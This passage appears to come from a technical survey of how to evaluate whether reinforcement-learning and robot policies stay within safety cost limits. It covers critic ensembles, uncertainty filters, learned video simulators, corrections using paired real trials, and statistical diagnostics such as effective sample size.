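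In their experiments, Wendl and colleagues measured uncertainty by the spread of an ensemble of neural networks. In a pole swing-up task, larger multipliers kept the cost within the limit more reliably, while smaller ones gave higher rewards. When the cost function is also learned, the theory adds $\beta$ times the cost function's uncertainty at each step.

Their algorithm, SOOPER, applies the bound while the system is running. It adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the next action and then following a conservative fallback policy. If the sum reaches the limit, it switches to the fallback policy for the rest of the episode. Costs stayed within the limits in five simulated tasks and on a real remote-controlled race car. The car's costs also stayed within the limit when the researchers trained its fallback policy on 25,000 logged transitions, about ten minutes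 of driving, with penalties on both reward and cost.

The guarantee requires a fallback policy that meets the limit in every plausible model, and SOOPER can react to costs as they occur. An evaluator who must approve a policy from a log has no such fallback and cannot react to costs, so these results do not show that the bound alone would have been a sufficient check.

### The spread of several cost critics

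A cost critic is a learned function that predicts cost-to-go directly. An evaluator can train $E$ of them and add $k$ standard deviations of their predictions to the mean:

$$\hat Q_{\text{upper}}(s,a)=\bar Q(s,a)+k\sqrt{\frac1E\sum_{i=1}^{E}\left(\hat Q_i(s,a)-\bar Q(s,a)\right)^2},\qquad\bar Q(s,a)=\frac1E\sum_{i=1}^{E}\hat Q_i(s,a)$$

Averaging this over the starting states and the target policy's actions gives a bound on the policy's cost. The bound is at least as conservative as one based on the spread of the critics' totals, because errors in different states cannot cancel.

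Wu and colleagues added this bound to a constrained learning algorithm in 2024 to correct the underestimation of costs described earlier. The algorithm's critics had the same architecture and training data and differed only in their initial weights. With $k=2$, the bound was generally above the real cost in the two tasks where the plain estimate had been too low.

Wu and colleagues' full method, Conservative Augmented Lagrangian (CAL), also stabilises learning near the limit. It mostly used $k=0.5$ with four or six critics. When they set $k$ to zero, the policies never settled within the limit in two navigation tasks, PointButton2 and CarButton1. However, early in training on PointButton2, the bound did not exceed the real cost, which they attribute to the costs being too sparse to learn easily.

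CAL was also tested on a real advertising platform with 47,244 advertisers, where the bidding policy could change only once a week. The constraint was each advertiser's target return. In the fourth week, CAL violated the target in 17.3% of cases, compared with 19.5% to 23.1% for four other methods, and its total payments were more than twice those of the next best method. The policy was therefore still useful despite the margin, but many violations remained.

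*Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses four critics with $k=2$ to learn from fixed data. It also trains a diffusion model to imitate the logged behaviour and keeps the new policy close to it. In four locomotion tasks with speed limits, the policies' costs were 0.89, 0.00, 0.79 and 0.30 times the cost limit. Policies that imitated all of the logged behaviour had costs between 4 and 19 times the limit. The method also trains its critics pessimistically and resolves conflicts between reward and cost, so these results do not show how much the ensemble contributed.

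Guo and colleagues also prove a bound that depends on how close the new policy is to the behaviour policy. Like the penalty's margin, this bound's margin grows with the square of the effective horizon. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a cost of at most 1 per step, a Kullback-Leibler divergence of one millionth between the two policies in every state gives a margin of 14, even if their actions have the same cost on average.

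### When the models share a mistake

The spread of an ensemble shows how much its members differ, which can be much less than how wrong they are. Suppose four critics have normally distributed errors that average zero, and the evaluator adds two standard deviations. The chance that the bound falls below the true cost depends on how strongly the critics' errors are correlated:

| Correlation between errors | Bound below the true cost |
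|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 30% |
| 0.99 | 44% |

Critics that learn from the same log are likely to be highly correlated, because an unusually safe sample lowers all their cost predictions. Refitting each critic on a random resample of the log reproduces this sampling error, which varying only the initial weights does not. Resampling still doesn't capture any error that comes from the model class.

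The robot's model without speed has such an error. Models refitted on resamples of 1,000 crossings predict an average cost of 0.038 with a standard deviation of 0.006. Adding two standard deviations gives 0.050, less than half the true cost of 0.11. Reaching the true cost would take 12 standard deviations, or about 120 with 100,000 crossings, because the predictions vary less with more data while their shared error stays the same. Using the highest prediction helps little, since the highest prediction from 20 refitted models averages only 0.049.

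The proof of the penalised bound is still correct, but its condition fails because the penalty is smaller than the model's error. The model understates the cost by $0.20-0.038=0.162$ at fast speed and overstates it by 0.018 at slow speed. A penalty equal to these errors would give a bound of $0.038+0.5\times0.162+0.5\times0.018=0.128$, which is above the true cost. The ensemble instead gives a penalty of about 0.012 at both speeds.

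Ensemble members with different inputs are more useful. If half of the models included speed, they would predict about 0.11 and the others 0.038. The mean would be 0.074 with a standard deviation of 0.036, so adding two standard deviations would raise the bound to about 0.146, and the policy would correctly fail. This works only if someone thinks to include speed and the log contains enough fast crossings to estimate its effect.

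### Treating high uncertainty as a failure

A penalty raises the estimated cost of an uncertain prediction, but a policy can still meet the cost limit if the penalty is too small. A stricter rule treats every prediction above an uncertainty threshold as a failure. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) uses this rule in a safety filter, which replaces a robot's next action if a learned model predicts that the action will make failure unavoidable.

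Seo and colleagues measure uncertainty for the whole transition, using the disagreement between several networks that predict the next state from the current state and action. They illustrate the need for this with a simulated car whose model was trained without data from inside one of the hazards. When a rollout took the car into that hazard, the model predicted that it would reappear in a safe place. A check of the predicted state alone could miss this error, because the safe place resembles states in the training data.

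In a manipulation task, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. The models learned from 3,000 trajectories, both safe and unsafe, and each method was then run from 1,000 starting positions.

| Method | Failures | Unfinished attempts | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Filter without uncertainty | 30% | 1% | 7% |
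| Conservative loss, CQL | 33% | 4% | 2% |
| Conservative loss, COMBO | 41% | 12% | 55% |
| High uncertainty treated as failure | 20% | 8% | 38% |

CQL and COMBO apply a soft penalty to the learned values of unfamiliar actions. Neither did better than the filter without uncertainty, and Seo and colleagues conclude that conservatism alone cannot replace identifying the failures. This evidence is indirect for cost bounds because neither method bases its penalty on measured uncertainty. A version of the filter that did not separate the system's randomness from the model's lack of knowledge had slightly fewer failures, at 18%, but left 28% of attempts unfinished.

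The threshold matters a great deal. In another test with the simulated car, the training data were 1,000 safe trajectories that never entered the failure region. The researchers compared the filter's verdicts with the exact set of safe states:

| Uncertainty threshold | Safe states accepted | Unsafe states caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 higher | 98% | 43% |
| Calibrated | 93% | 95% |
| 0.3 lower | 85% | 96% |

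Seo and colleagues calibrated the threshold by conformal prediction, which sets it from the uncertainties on held-out trajectories. This limits how often the filter raises a false alarm on trajectories like those in the training data, but it doesn't guarantee what share of wrong predictions the filter catches. They also warn that predictions can be biased even within the region the data cover, where the threshold would accept them. The robot's model that omits speed would have this problem, because the log contains both speeds and the model's refitted versions agree with each other.

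### False passes and needless rejections

A larger margin prevents more false passes but also rejects more policies that meet the limit. Suppose the evaluator compares the robot's target policy with an acceptable policy that goes fast at 30% of crossings and has a true cost of 0.074. The table gives the chance of each error with 1,000 crossings and a margin of $k$ standard deviations, assuming the estimates are approximately normal.

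| Margin $k$ | Violating policy passes, model with speed | Acceptable policy fails, model with speed | Violating policy passes, model without speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 2% | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 7% | 14% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 46% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 0.02% | 82% | over 99.9% |

A margin of two standard deviations makes a false pass unlikely if the model includes speed, but it rejects the acceptable policy almost half the time. With 10,000 crossings, the same margin would almost never reject the acceptable policy, and the chance of a false pass would fall to 0.02%. If the model omits speed, neither more data nor any of these margins prevents the false pass.

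A pessimistic method can be too cautious on one task and not cautious enough on another. Guo and colleagues also ran CPQ, an earlier method that assigns high costs to unfamiliar actions. On a four-legged robot, its policy incurred no cost but earned less reward than the worst episode in the log. On HalfCheetah, its policy incurred a cost of 14.7 times the limit.

Ni and colleagues argue for learning from long simulations without explicit conservatism. They show that many earlier methods amount to assuming the worst case over a set of models. In methods that avoid actions missing from the log, this set includes no uncertainty about the logged transitions. Such a method would therefore not protect against a dangerous transition that could have followed a logged action but did not occur in the log.

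The Bayesian alternative they discuss averages over the plausible models instead of preparing for the worst one. Averaging avoids rejecting a policy because of one extreme model, and it suits a learner who wants high expected reward. But whether a policy satisfies a constraint can then depend on assumptions made before seeing any data. In the earlier example, where the robot had always gone slow, the policy would pass if the assumed average stop rate at fast speed were 0.18 or lower, although the true rate is 0.20.

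## Learned world simulators for robots, and correction with real trials

Real trials of the target policy can reveal a mistake that every model in an ensemble makes, which disagreement among the models does not. Robotics researchers have begun to combine a few such trials with many runs in a learned simulator. The newest learned simulators generate video that predicts what a robot's cameras would see after each action, so researchers can use them to test policies that act on camera images.

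### Testing a policy in generated video

A video simulator is a dynamics model whose states are images. A test has four steps:

1. Take a starting image from the robot's cameras and an instruction, such as "put the banana in the bowl".
2. Give both to the policy, which returns a short sequence of actions.
3. Generate the frames that would follow those actions, and return them to the policy so that it can choose its next actions. Repeat until the episode ends.
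4. Have a judge score the finished video.

The average score is a model-based estimate, and the model's errors compound over an episode as in any rollout. Some policies also need the robot's joint positions, which *ProWorld* (2026) generates along with the video. Some tests leave out the feedback in step 3 and generate video for actions the policy has already taken elsewhere. These tests check the video but not how the policy would react to mistakes in it.

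The judge can be a person or a vision-language model, an AI model that takes both images and text. According to *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a system called WorldGym starts from real images and has a vision-language model score the results. The judge adds an error of its own:

$$\text{judged cost}-\text{real cost}=\underbrace{(\text{judged}-\text{shown in the video})}_{\text{judge's error}}+\underbrace{(\text{shown in the video}-\text{real})}_{\text{simulator's error}}$$

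These errors can cancel by chance. Suppose a policy really causes a stop in 8% of runs, the videos show only half of these stops, and the judge reports a stop in 4% of the videos that have none. The judged rate is then also about 8%, but the errors would not cancel for a policy with a different stop rate. The judge's error is therefore worth measuring separately, by having people score a sample of the same videos.

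In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had two AI models label the outcomes of real and simulated episodes. The models agreed on 90.1% of the outcomes, and an expert settled the rest. People checked a sample of the agreed labels and confirmed 97%. A 3% labeling error matters little when estimating the success rate of a policy that succeeds half of the time, but it could affect whether a rare cost appears to be under its limit.

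Even if the judge made no mistakes, the simulator's error would remain. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites a test in which robot programs written by coding agents succeeded in 72 of 80 trials in digitally rebuilt scenes and in 62 of 80 on the real robot. The simulated failure rate was 10%, less than half the real rate of 22.5%.

### Comparisons with real robots

The Gemini Robotics team at Google DeepMind ran one of the largest comparisons with real robots, described in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). They fine-tuned Veo 2, a general video model, on robot data to generate matching views from a two-armed robot's four cameras. They then tested eight versions of a policy on five tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Each episode lasted eight seconds, and people judged the videos. The whole study included more than 1,600 real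 trials.

The simulator ranked the eight policies accurately, but its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones. The same happened when the team edited the starting images to add unfamiliar objects or backgrounds and then rebuilt those scenes with real props. For the best policy, the correlation between predicted and real success across four kinds of change was 0.86. If the cost is task failure, the simulator overestimates it, which is the cautious direction. This may not be true of other costs, because the simulator had trouble with contact between objects, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere.

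The team also searched for safety violations by generating scenes that contained a hazard. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it closed it with scissors still inside. The team reproduced both behaviours on the real robot, using props. Such a search can show that a policy is unsafe, but it does not estimate how often violations would happen in normal use, because the team chose the scenes for their hazards. It therefore cannot establish that a cost is below a limit.

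*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports even closer agreement with real robots, with a correlation of 0.983 between predicted and real success rates. Its simulator received the starting image and recorded actions from 90 sessions for each of six policies, and GPT-5 judged the 540 resulting videos.

### Comparisons with other simulators

Many studies use a conventional physics simulator as the reference because it can run thousands of trials and the outcome of each is always available. Agreement with such a reference cannot reveal errors in the physics simulator itself.

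In *PrimeSim*, Davies, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared their video simulator with LIBERO, a physics simulator of a single robot arm. They ran eight policies from the same 300 starting states in both. The policies' success rates in LIBERO ranged from 29.3% to 85.0%. PrimeSim ranked all eight in the same order as LIBERO, and its success rates differed from LIBERO's by 2.8 percentage points on average and 7.0 at most. Another video model, trained further on LIBERO data, was off by 8.3 points on average and underestimated the best policy's success rate by 18.3 points.

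An image classifier judged each episode in this test, and the episode counted as a success if the classifier detected success in any frame. Under this rule, a small error rate per frame can produce a large error rate per episode. If the classifier had an independent 0.1% chance of a false detection in each of 100 frames, it would count about 10% of failed episodes as successes.

WorldFailBench tests whether a simulator also reproduces failures accurately. Its largest experiment compared seven video models with RoboTwin, a physics simulator of two-armed robots, on 20 tasks with five policies and 50 episodes for each combination. Across policies, the best model's success rates had a correlation of 0.597 with RoboTwin's, but its correlation for the stage at which policies failed was only 0.052. Chance variation does not explain the drop, because a second set of RoboTwin runs had correlations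 of 0.942 and 0.903 with the first on these two measures.

The models also gave inaccurate predictions of how often policies failed by choosing the wrong target and how often they failed by carrying out the right step badly. The average error in these rates was between 16 and 34 percentage points, compared with 6 for the repeated reference runs. These errors matter for estimating constraint cost because kinds of failure differ in cost. If dropping a glass counts toward the constraint cost and reaching for the wrong glass does not, a simulator that predicts one in place of the other can get the cost wrong even when its predicted success rate is right.

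Zhang and colleagues also looked for small changes in a scene that made a policy much less reliable. They found 60 such pairs of conditions in RoboTwin, and the models underestimated the change in success rate in 95.2% of the comparisons. In one case, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees lowered a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%, but only two of the seven models predicted any decline, and both predicted 20 points. The models may do better on ordinary pairs, since the researchers selected ones with large changes in success rate. But an evaluator who wants to know where a policy stops being safe needs to find these large changes.

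The benchmark also includes 400 trials on a real humanoid robot, but the results above all come from the physics simulator.

### Successes that never happened

The most dangerous simulator error is showing a success where the real robot would fail. If a dropped object has a cost of 1, each false success replaces a 1 with a 0, so the estimated cost is too low. *MiraBench* (2026) calls this optimism bias and measures it with action sequences that should fail.

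*DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes the bias to training data that consist mostly of successful demonstrations. A model trained on few missed grasps may show the object rising with the gripper even when the grasp misses. A log from a cautious behaviour policy also contains few failures.

Two video simulators, DreamTrue and the baseline Ctrl-World, replayed 240 recorded episodes from four policies. People judged the replays, and RoboTwin served as the reference. In RoboTwin, 144 of the episodes failed. Ctrl-World showed 26 of these failures as successes, while DreamTrue showed 12. DreamTrue's training included altered actions that were likely to fail, and a second model penalised physically implausible results during training.

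DreamTrue's overall failure rate was almost exactly right, at 59.6% compared with a true rate of 60%. This was partly luck, because it also showed 11 of the 96 successes as failures. If a simulator misses a share $m$ of the real failures and shows a share $f$ of the successes as failures, a policy with a true failure rate of $p$ appears to have a rate of

$$p\,(1-m)+(1-p)\,f$$

With DreamTrue's shares, 8.3% and 11.5%, a policy that fails 90% of the time would appear to fail 84% of the time, and one that fails 5% of the time would appear to fail 15%. A simulator's bias can therefore be small for one group of policies and large for another.

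Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, tried to repair existing simulators. They altered the actions in successful demonstrations (for instance by loosening the grip or releasing an object too early) and ran the altered versions to see which failed. On 484 failures in LIBERO, a standard model predicted success about 80% of the time. After further training on verified failures and successes, four versions of the model predicted success 38% of the time on average. On a real robot arm, the share of failures that looked like successes fell from 90% to 33%, in two evaluations of 15 failures each. ProWorld also trains on failed interactions, which reduced its false successes.

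A less optimistic simulator can still be inaccurate. On another set of LIBERO tasks, Xu and colleagues' model predicted success for only 2.5% of the failures, but it also predicted failure for 99% of the successes. Because it predicted failure almost regardless of the real outcome, an evaluator who used it would reject nearly every policy, including the good ones.

### Why a correct ranking is not enough

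Most of these studies emphasise correlation. As *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) explains, the correlation is high when policies that do well in reality also do well in the generated video. It does not change if every prediction is too low by the same factor. Suppose a video simulator shows only half of the delivery robot's emergency stops:

| Share of crossings taken fast | True stops per crossing | Simulated stops per crossing | Verdict at a limit of 0.10 |
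|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.02 | 0.01 | correct pass |
| 50% | 0.11 | 0.055 | false pass |
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.10 | false pass |

The ranking is perfect and the correlation is exactly 1, but two policies that violate the constraint appear to satisfy it. PrimeSim's results include the gaps themselves, which are more informative here. A mean gap of 2.8 points is small enough for choosing between policies whose success rates differ by 10 points, but the robot's target policy exceeds its limit by only one point.

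The agreement figures are also for task success rather than safety cost. A judge who checked only whether the laptop was closed would have recorded a success even though the scissors were still inside. *RoboPhys-3D* (2026) is one of the few studies to score collision safety. Its ranking of video models on that score is quite different from its rankings on several measures of task performance. A simulator's accuracy in predicting task success is therefore weak evidence that it predicts collisions well.

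*World Models for Embodied Intelligence* argues that a simulator cannot by itself certify a policy trained inside it, because training favours policies that benefit from the simulator's errors. Davies and colleagues did not see this problem in a short test. After 200 training steps in PrimeSim, a policy's success rate in LIBERO had risen from 61.7% to 73.2%, and PrimeSim's estimate was 71.9%. Longer training would give a policy more opportunity to exploit the simulator's errors.

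### Correcting the simulator with paired trials

A few real trials can measure the simulator's bias directly. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called SureSim. It uses prediction-powered inference, a statistical technique that combines many predictions with a few real measurements.

The evaluator runs the target policy on the real robot $n$ times and recreates each trial in the simulator, with the same objects in the same places. The evaluator also runs $N$ additional simulations. Let $Y_i$ be the real cost of trial $i$ and $f_i$ the simulated cost. In its simplest form, the estimate is

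$$\hat J_{\text{paired}}=\frac1N\sum_{k=n+1}^{n+N}f_k+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(Y_i-f_i\right)$$

The simulated costs cancel on average, so the estimate is unbiased no matter how inaccurate the simulator is. The main version of SureSim is slightly different because its first average also includes the simulated halves of the pairs.

This is the one-step doubly robust estimator, with a whole episode treated as the step. The simulator supplies the prediction, and the difference between real and simulated cost is the residual. The importance weights are all 1 because the target policy produced the real trials, so the evaluator doesn't need to know the behaviour policy's probabilities, and no product of ratios can become extreme over long episodes. However, the robot has to run the target policy before anyone knows whether it is safe. That may be acceptable when the constraint cost counts emergency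 stops on a test track, but not when it counts overdoses.

Suppose a simulator shows an emergency stop in 2% of 10,000 runs. In 100 paired trials, the real robot stops 8 times, and the simulator shows 2 of those stops and no others. The average difference is 0.06, so the estimate is $0.02+0.06=0.08$. Six of the differences are 1 and the rest are 0, which gives a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.06-0.06^2}{100}+\frac{0.02\times0.98}{10{,}000}}\approx0.024$$

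| | Estimated stop rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator alone | 2% | 0.14 points |
| Real trials alone | 8% | 2.7 points |
| Simulator corrected with paired trials | 8% | 2.4 points |
| The same, if the simulator's 2 stops fall in the wrong trials | 8% | 3.1 points |

With a limit of 5%, the policy would wrongly pass on the simulator's estimate alone, and that estimate would have a very small standard error. The paired trials remove the bias, and the simulator reduces the noise by about as much as 30 more real trials would.

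The last row of the table has the same simulated stop rate, but its standard error is larger than that of the real trials alone. When stops are rare, the correction reduces the noise only if more than half of the simulated stops also occur in the matching real trials, so a correct overall stop rate is not enough.

### How much SureSim saved

Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a real robot arm that picked up about 120 household objects and toys. Their simulator was a physics engine, ManiSkill3, not a video model. They scored each attempt between 0 and 1, with partial credit for a grasp, and used 60 paired trials for each estimate. With the correction, they needed over 25% fewer real trials for one policy, and over 20% fewer for another, than they would have needed to get equally narrow intervals without a simulator.

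In a third test, the simulator made the estimate worse. The policy was nearly perfect on the easiest starting positions, with an average real score of 0.983, and the simulated scores were unrelated to the little variation that remained. The real scores had a variance of 0.014, and the differences between real and simulated scores had a variance of 0.029. Policies close to meeting a strict safety limit present a similar problem, because their unwanted events are rare and hard to predict individually.

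The additional simulations must also resemble the real trials. Badithela and colleagues took their extra objects from a digital library, and one policy scored 0.772 in simulation with these objects but 0.820 in simulation with copies of the real ones. The formula above then gives about 0.78, although the average real score was 0.825, so the mismatch made the policy look worse. If the extra scenes had been easier than the real ones, the formula would have underestimated the policy's cost.

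A small number of paired trials may contain no unwanted events. Suppose the limit is 1%, the true stop rate is 2%, and the simulated rate is 0.1%. A set of 100 real trials then has a 13% chance of containing no stops. If the simulated copies contain none either, every paired difference is zero, and the corrected estimate is 0.1% with a standard error of 0.03 percentage points. SureSim therefore uses confidence intervals that are valid for any number of trials instead of the usual standard error. Without a simulator, it would take about 300 real trials without a stop to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

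### When trials cannot be paired

Recreating each real trial in simulation takes work and is sometimes impossible. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same paired correction but rebuilds the scenes from images. *X4Val* (2026) replaces the matching simulated run with a learned prediction of the outcome. In a block-stacking test, it used 5,000 simulated runs, 100 real runs, and photographs of other real scenes in which the robot did not have to act.

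Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, avoid pairing by using simulators only to plan a statistical test. The test treats each possible value $\mu$ of the true cost as a claim to bet against. The evaluator starts with a wealth of 1, chooses a stake $\lambda$ before each real trial, and multiplies the wealth by

$$1+\lambda\,(Y-\mu)$$

If $\mu$ is the true cost, the wealth does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The evaluator can therefore reject any value of $\mu$ for which the wealth reaches 20. Simulators influence the stakes, but only real outcomes change the wealth, so a bad simulator slows the test but does not invalidate it.

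To approve the delivery robot's policy, an evaluator would have to reject every stop rate above the limit of 0.10. With a stake of $-1$ against a rate of 0.10, each crossing without a stop multiplies the wealth by 1.1, and each stop multiplies it by 0.1. The wealth passes 20 after 32 crossings without a stop, and the test rejects higher rates at least as soon. A single stop sets the test back by about 24 crossings. If a simulator predicts few stops, the evaluator would have reason to use a larger stake, which shortens the test if the prediction is right but loses more wealth at each stop if it is wrong.

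Chen and Weng report intervals about 52% narrower on average than those from earlier methods, and about 32% narrower with 30 or fewer trials. The guarantee also holds no matter how often the evaluator checks the result. This is useful when trials are risky, because the evaluator can stop as soon as the evidence is clear.

Engineers usually update a policy many times, and each new version is another chance for a false pass. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, limit the total risk by giving each test its own allowance for error and fixing the sum of the allowances. For example, allowances of 2.5%, 1.25%, 0.625% and so on never add up to more than 5%. This bounds the chance that at least one of the versions ever deployed violates the cost limit. With a poor simulator, the method needs more real data, but the guarantee is no weaker.

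## From data to verdict: choosing an estimator and testing it for model bias

Real trials can reveal a model's bias, but someone first has to decide from the log whether the target policy is safe enough for a trial. The evaluator should examine the log before comparing estimates, because some faults in the data make every estimator wrong by about the same amount.

### Known probabilities and missing actions

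The evaluator needs the behaviour policy's probability of choosing each logged action, ideally recorded at the time. A quick check on these probabilities is that the importance weights should average about 1, a diagnostic included in *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020). The outdated settings file listed the delivery robot as going fast at 20% of crossings, when the true rate was 10%. With the file's probabilities, the weights average 0.81, which is about ten standard errors below 1 in a log of 1,000 crossings.

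The test misses hidden influences on the choice of action. In the earlier example of the unrecorded camera reading, the weights are based on the overall rate of 10% and average exactly 1, yet importance sampling gives 0.0425 instead of 0.11.

Agreement between estimators does not rule out a hidden influence either, and sometimes they agree by construction. Suppose an evaluator sorts the log into groups of similar states, estimates the logging probabilities by counting actions in each group, and uses each action's average cost in the group as the cost model. Every record of a given action in a group then has the same weight, and the residuals of those records sum to zero. The model-based, importance sampling and doubly robust estimates are therefore identical, whether or not they are right.

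*JUBILEE* includes a case like this, in which hidden traits of simulated borrowers affected both who received a field visit and who repaid. Over 20 runs, five such methods agreed to within about \$2 on average but underestimated the value of a field-visit policy by about \$57 out of \$271. Only 2 of the 20 nominal 90% doubly robust intervals contained the true value. Estimates from deliberately randomised decisions avoided the large error, but their intervals were about three times as wide.

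The evaluator should also count how often the log contains each of the target policy's actions in the states where the policy would take it, because small residuals do not show that coverage is adequate. In an example from *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, the target policy replaces an engine at high mileage, but the log contains no such replacement. A model that overstates the value of that missing action by ten units can still fit every logged transition with zero residual. Its values for the logged actions are then 7.4 to 9 units too high, when the true values are about 4 to 5. A cost model could underestimate cost in the same way.

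### Effective sample size

The effective sample size summarises how unevenly the weight is spread over the log:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\right)^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i^2}$$

Here $w_i$ is the importance weight of trajectory $i$. The effective sample size is $n$ if all the weights are equal, and it approaches 1 if a single trajectory has nearly all the weight. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) describes it as the number of full-information examples the log can provide. For single robot crossings, the weights average 1 and their squares average 2.78, so the effective sample size is about $n/2.78$, or 360 for a log of 1,000 crossings and 18 for a log of 50.

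According to *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018), the measure approximates how many samples from the target policy itself would give the same variance. The approximation is too high for the robot. With 1,000 logged crossings, weighted importance sampling is only as precise as 229 crossings under the target policy, because most stops happen at fast speed, where the weights are largest.

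*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) explains that if the target policy always takes the same action in a given state, importance sampling in effect keeps only the trajectories that match the policy throughout. In another engine example from the economics survey, the behaviour policy chose between two actions at random for four steps. Only one of the 12 logged trajectories matched the target policy at every step, and its weight was 16.

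Medical logs often have very small effective samples. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, evaluated learned treatment policies on the records of 44,894 stroke patients. The effective sample size was about 94 patients, or 0.21%, compared with a suggested minimum of 10%. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, the effective sample size was 1.9 out of 500 patients, and one patient had two-thirds of the weight. Even a policy trained to imitate the clinicians had an effective sample size of 2.46, because small differences at each step multiply over a patient's stay.

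At a second site, the sepsis researchers required an effective sample size of at least 10% of the patients at every step and limited each patient to about 10% of the total weight. They mixed each new policy with the local clinicians' estimated policy until the mixture met both conditions. Mixing made evaluation more feasible, but the result applies to the mixture, not the original policy.

Over long episodes, the calculated effective sample size is too high. The earlier log of 100 trajectories, each with ten robot crossings, has an effective sample size of 3.6, which is that high only because the log lacks the rare trajectories with the largest weights. Their absence also lowers the average weight to 0.36. A low effective sample size is therefore a reliable warning, but a high one is weaker evidence that the log is adequate.

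### Counting the costs that carry the most weight

The effective sample size does not depend on the costs, so it cannot show whether the heavily weighted crossings include any emergency stops. A log of 50 crossings contains one emergency stop at fast speed on average, and 36% of such logs contain none. Each fast stop adds $5/50=0.10$ to the importance sampling estimate, which is as much as the entire limit. With 1,000 crossings there are about 20 fast stops, and each adds only 0.005. Going by Iyanda and Arief's results, 20 heavily weighted events is a reasonable minimum for using the usual standard error.

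With fewer events, exact limits for the event rates are safer. The earlier log with no stops in five fast crossings and one in 45 slow ones gave a false pass, even with a margin of two standard errors. For that log, exact binomial limits, at 97.5% confidence each, allow a stop rate of up to 0.52 at fast speed and 0.118 at slow speed. The target policy's cost could then be as high as

$$0.5\times0.52+0.5\times0.118\approx0.32$$

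This bound holds with at least 95% confidence and prevents the false pass. With many states, separate limits for each state and action quickly become too wide to be useful. When safety requires a strict guarantee and there is enough data, Hanna and colleagues recommend importance sampling with a concentration inequality, which is valid for any log size.

### Three estimates side by side

The evaluator can now calculate a model-based, a doubly robust and a weighted doubly robust estimate, and should report all three. For the robot's model without speed and the average log of 1,000 crossings, they are:

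| | Estimate | Standard error | Estimate plus two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based | 0.038 | 0.006 | 0.050 |
| Doubly robust | 0.110 | 0.022 | 0.153 |
| Weighted doubly robust | 0.110 | 0.021 | 0.151 |

The model for the first row should be fitted specifically to evaluate the target policy. Rhee compared fitted Q evaluation with the values that learning algorithms predicted for their own policies. Over about 450 training runs, the algorithms' estimates were 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q evaluation.

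The standard error of a model-based estimate should include the uncertainty from fitting the model. *JUBILEE* tested bootstrap intervals that kept one fitted model and resampled only its predictions. These intervals were about \$1 wide and almost never contained the true value, even without hidden influences. Refitting the model to each resample gave intervals for the field-visit policy that were about \$70 wide and contained the true value in 18 or 19 of 20 runs.

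The usual standard error is suitable for the doubly robust estimate if the log has enough relevant data. In the economics survey's simulation of 1,000 eight-step trajectories, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 94.5% of the time. For the weighted estimate and MAGIC, the evaluator can use the bootstrap described earlier.

### Testing the gap between the model and its correction

The doubly robust estimate minus the model-based estimate equals the sum of weighted residuals over each trajectory's steps, averaged across trajectories. If the weights are exact and the model comes from separate data, this gap is an unbiased estimate of how much the model understates the target policy's cost. Dividing the gap by its standard error gives a test for model bias. For the robot, the gap averages 0.072 and one weighted residual has a variance of 0.466. The average gap is therefore about 3.3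 standard errors with 1,000 crossings and 0.75 with 50.

The log size at which the gap averages two standard errors is

$$n=\frac{4\times0.466}{0.072^2}\approx360$$

With 360 crossings, the test detects the wrong model only about half of the time. It takes nearly 1,000 to raise that to 90%.

With 50 crossings, the test almost never detects the model's bias. The few fast stops that widen the gap also increase its estimated standard error, so the gap reaches two standard errors in fewer than 1% of such logs. An evaluator who trusts the model unless the test rejects it would therefore accept this wrong model in nearly every log of this size.

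A safer approach is to estimate how large the gap could plausibly be. With 1,000 crossings, the gap plus two standard errors is 0.115. Adding that to the model's estimate gives 0.153, the same as the upper bound in the doubly robust row of the table. The model-based estimate therefore cannot justify a pass that the doubly robust bound does not support.

Comparing predictions with outcomes separately for each action can detect the error sooner. The robot's model predicts 3.8 stops in 100 fast crossings, but the average log has 20, a difference of more than eight standard deviations under the model. In a log with only five fast crossings, two or more stops would be strong evidence against the model, which gives that result a probability of 1.3%. At the true stop rate, it happens 26% of the time. The weighted gap is still needed to measure the error in the estimate, because this check can also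 reject a model whose errors cancel for the target policy.

When a test fails, the evaluator can improve the model but should then repeat the test on new data. Revising the model until the gap disappears on the same log would make the test meaningless.

If the effective sample is too small for the residual test, the evaluator needs other ways to find the model's weaknesses. Rhee's fitted Q evaluation initially showed an improvement of 0.0101 over the physicians' decisions, with a p-value of 0.0002. Rhee suspected that the outcome scores reflected how ill the patients had been on admission, and subtracted the part of each outcome that a separate model could predict from that. The improvement fell to 0.0025 and was no longer statistically significant. Rhee estimates that the subtraction could remove up to 27% of a real benefit, which is too little to explain the drop.

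### Predicting the behaviour policy's own cost

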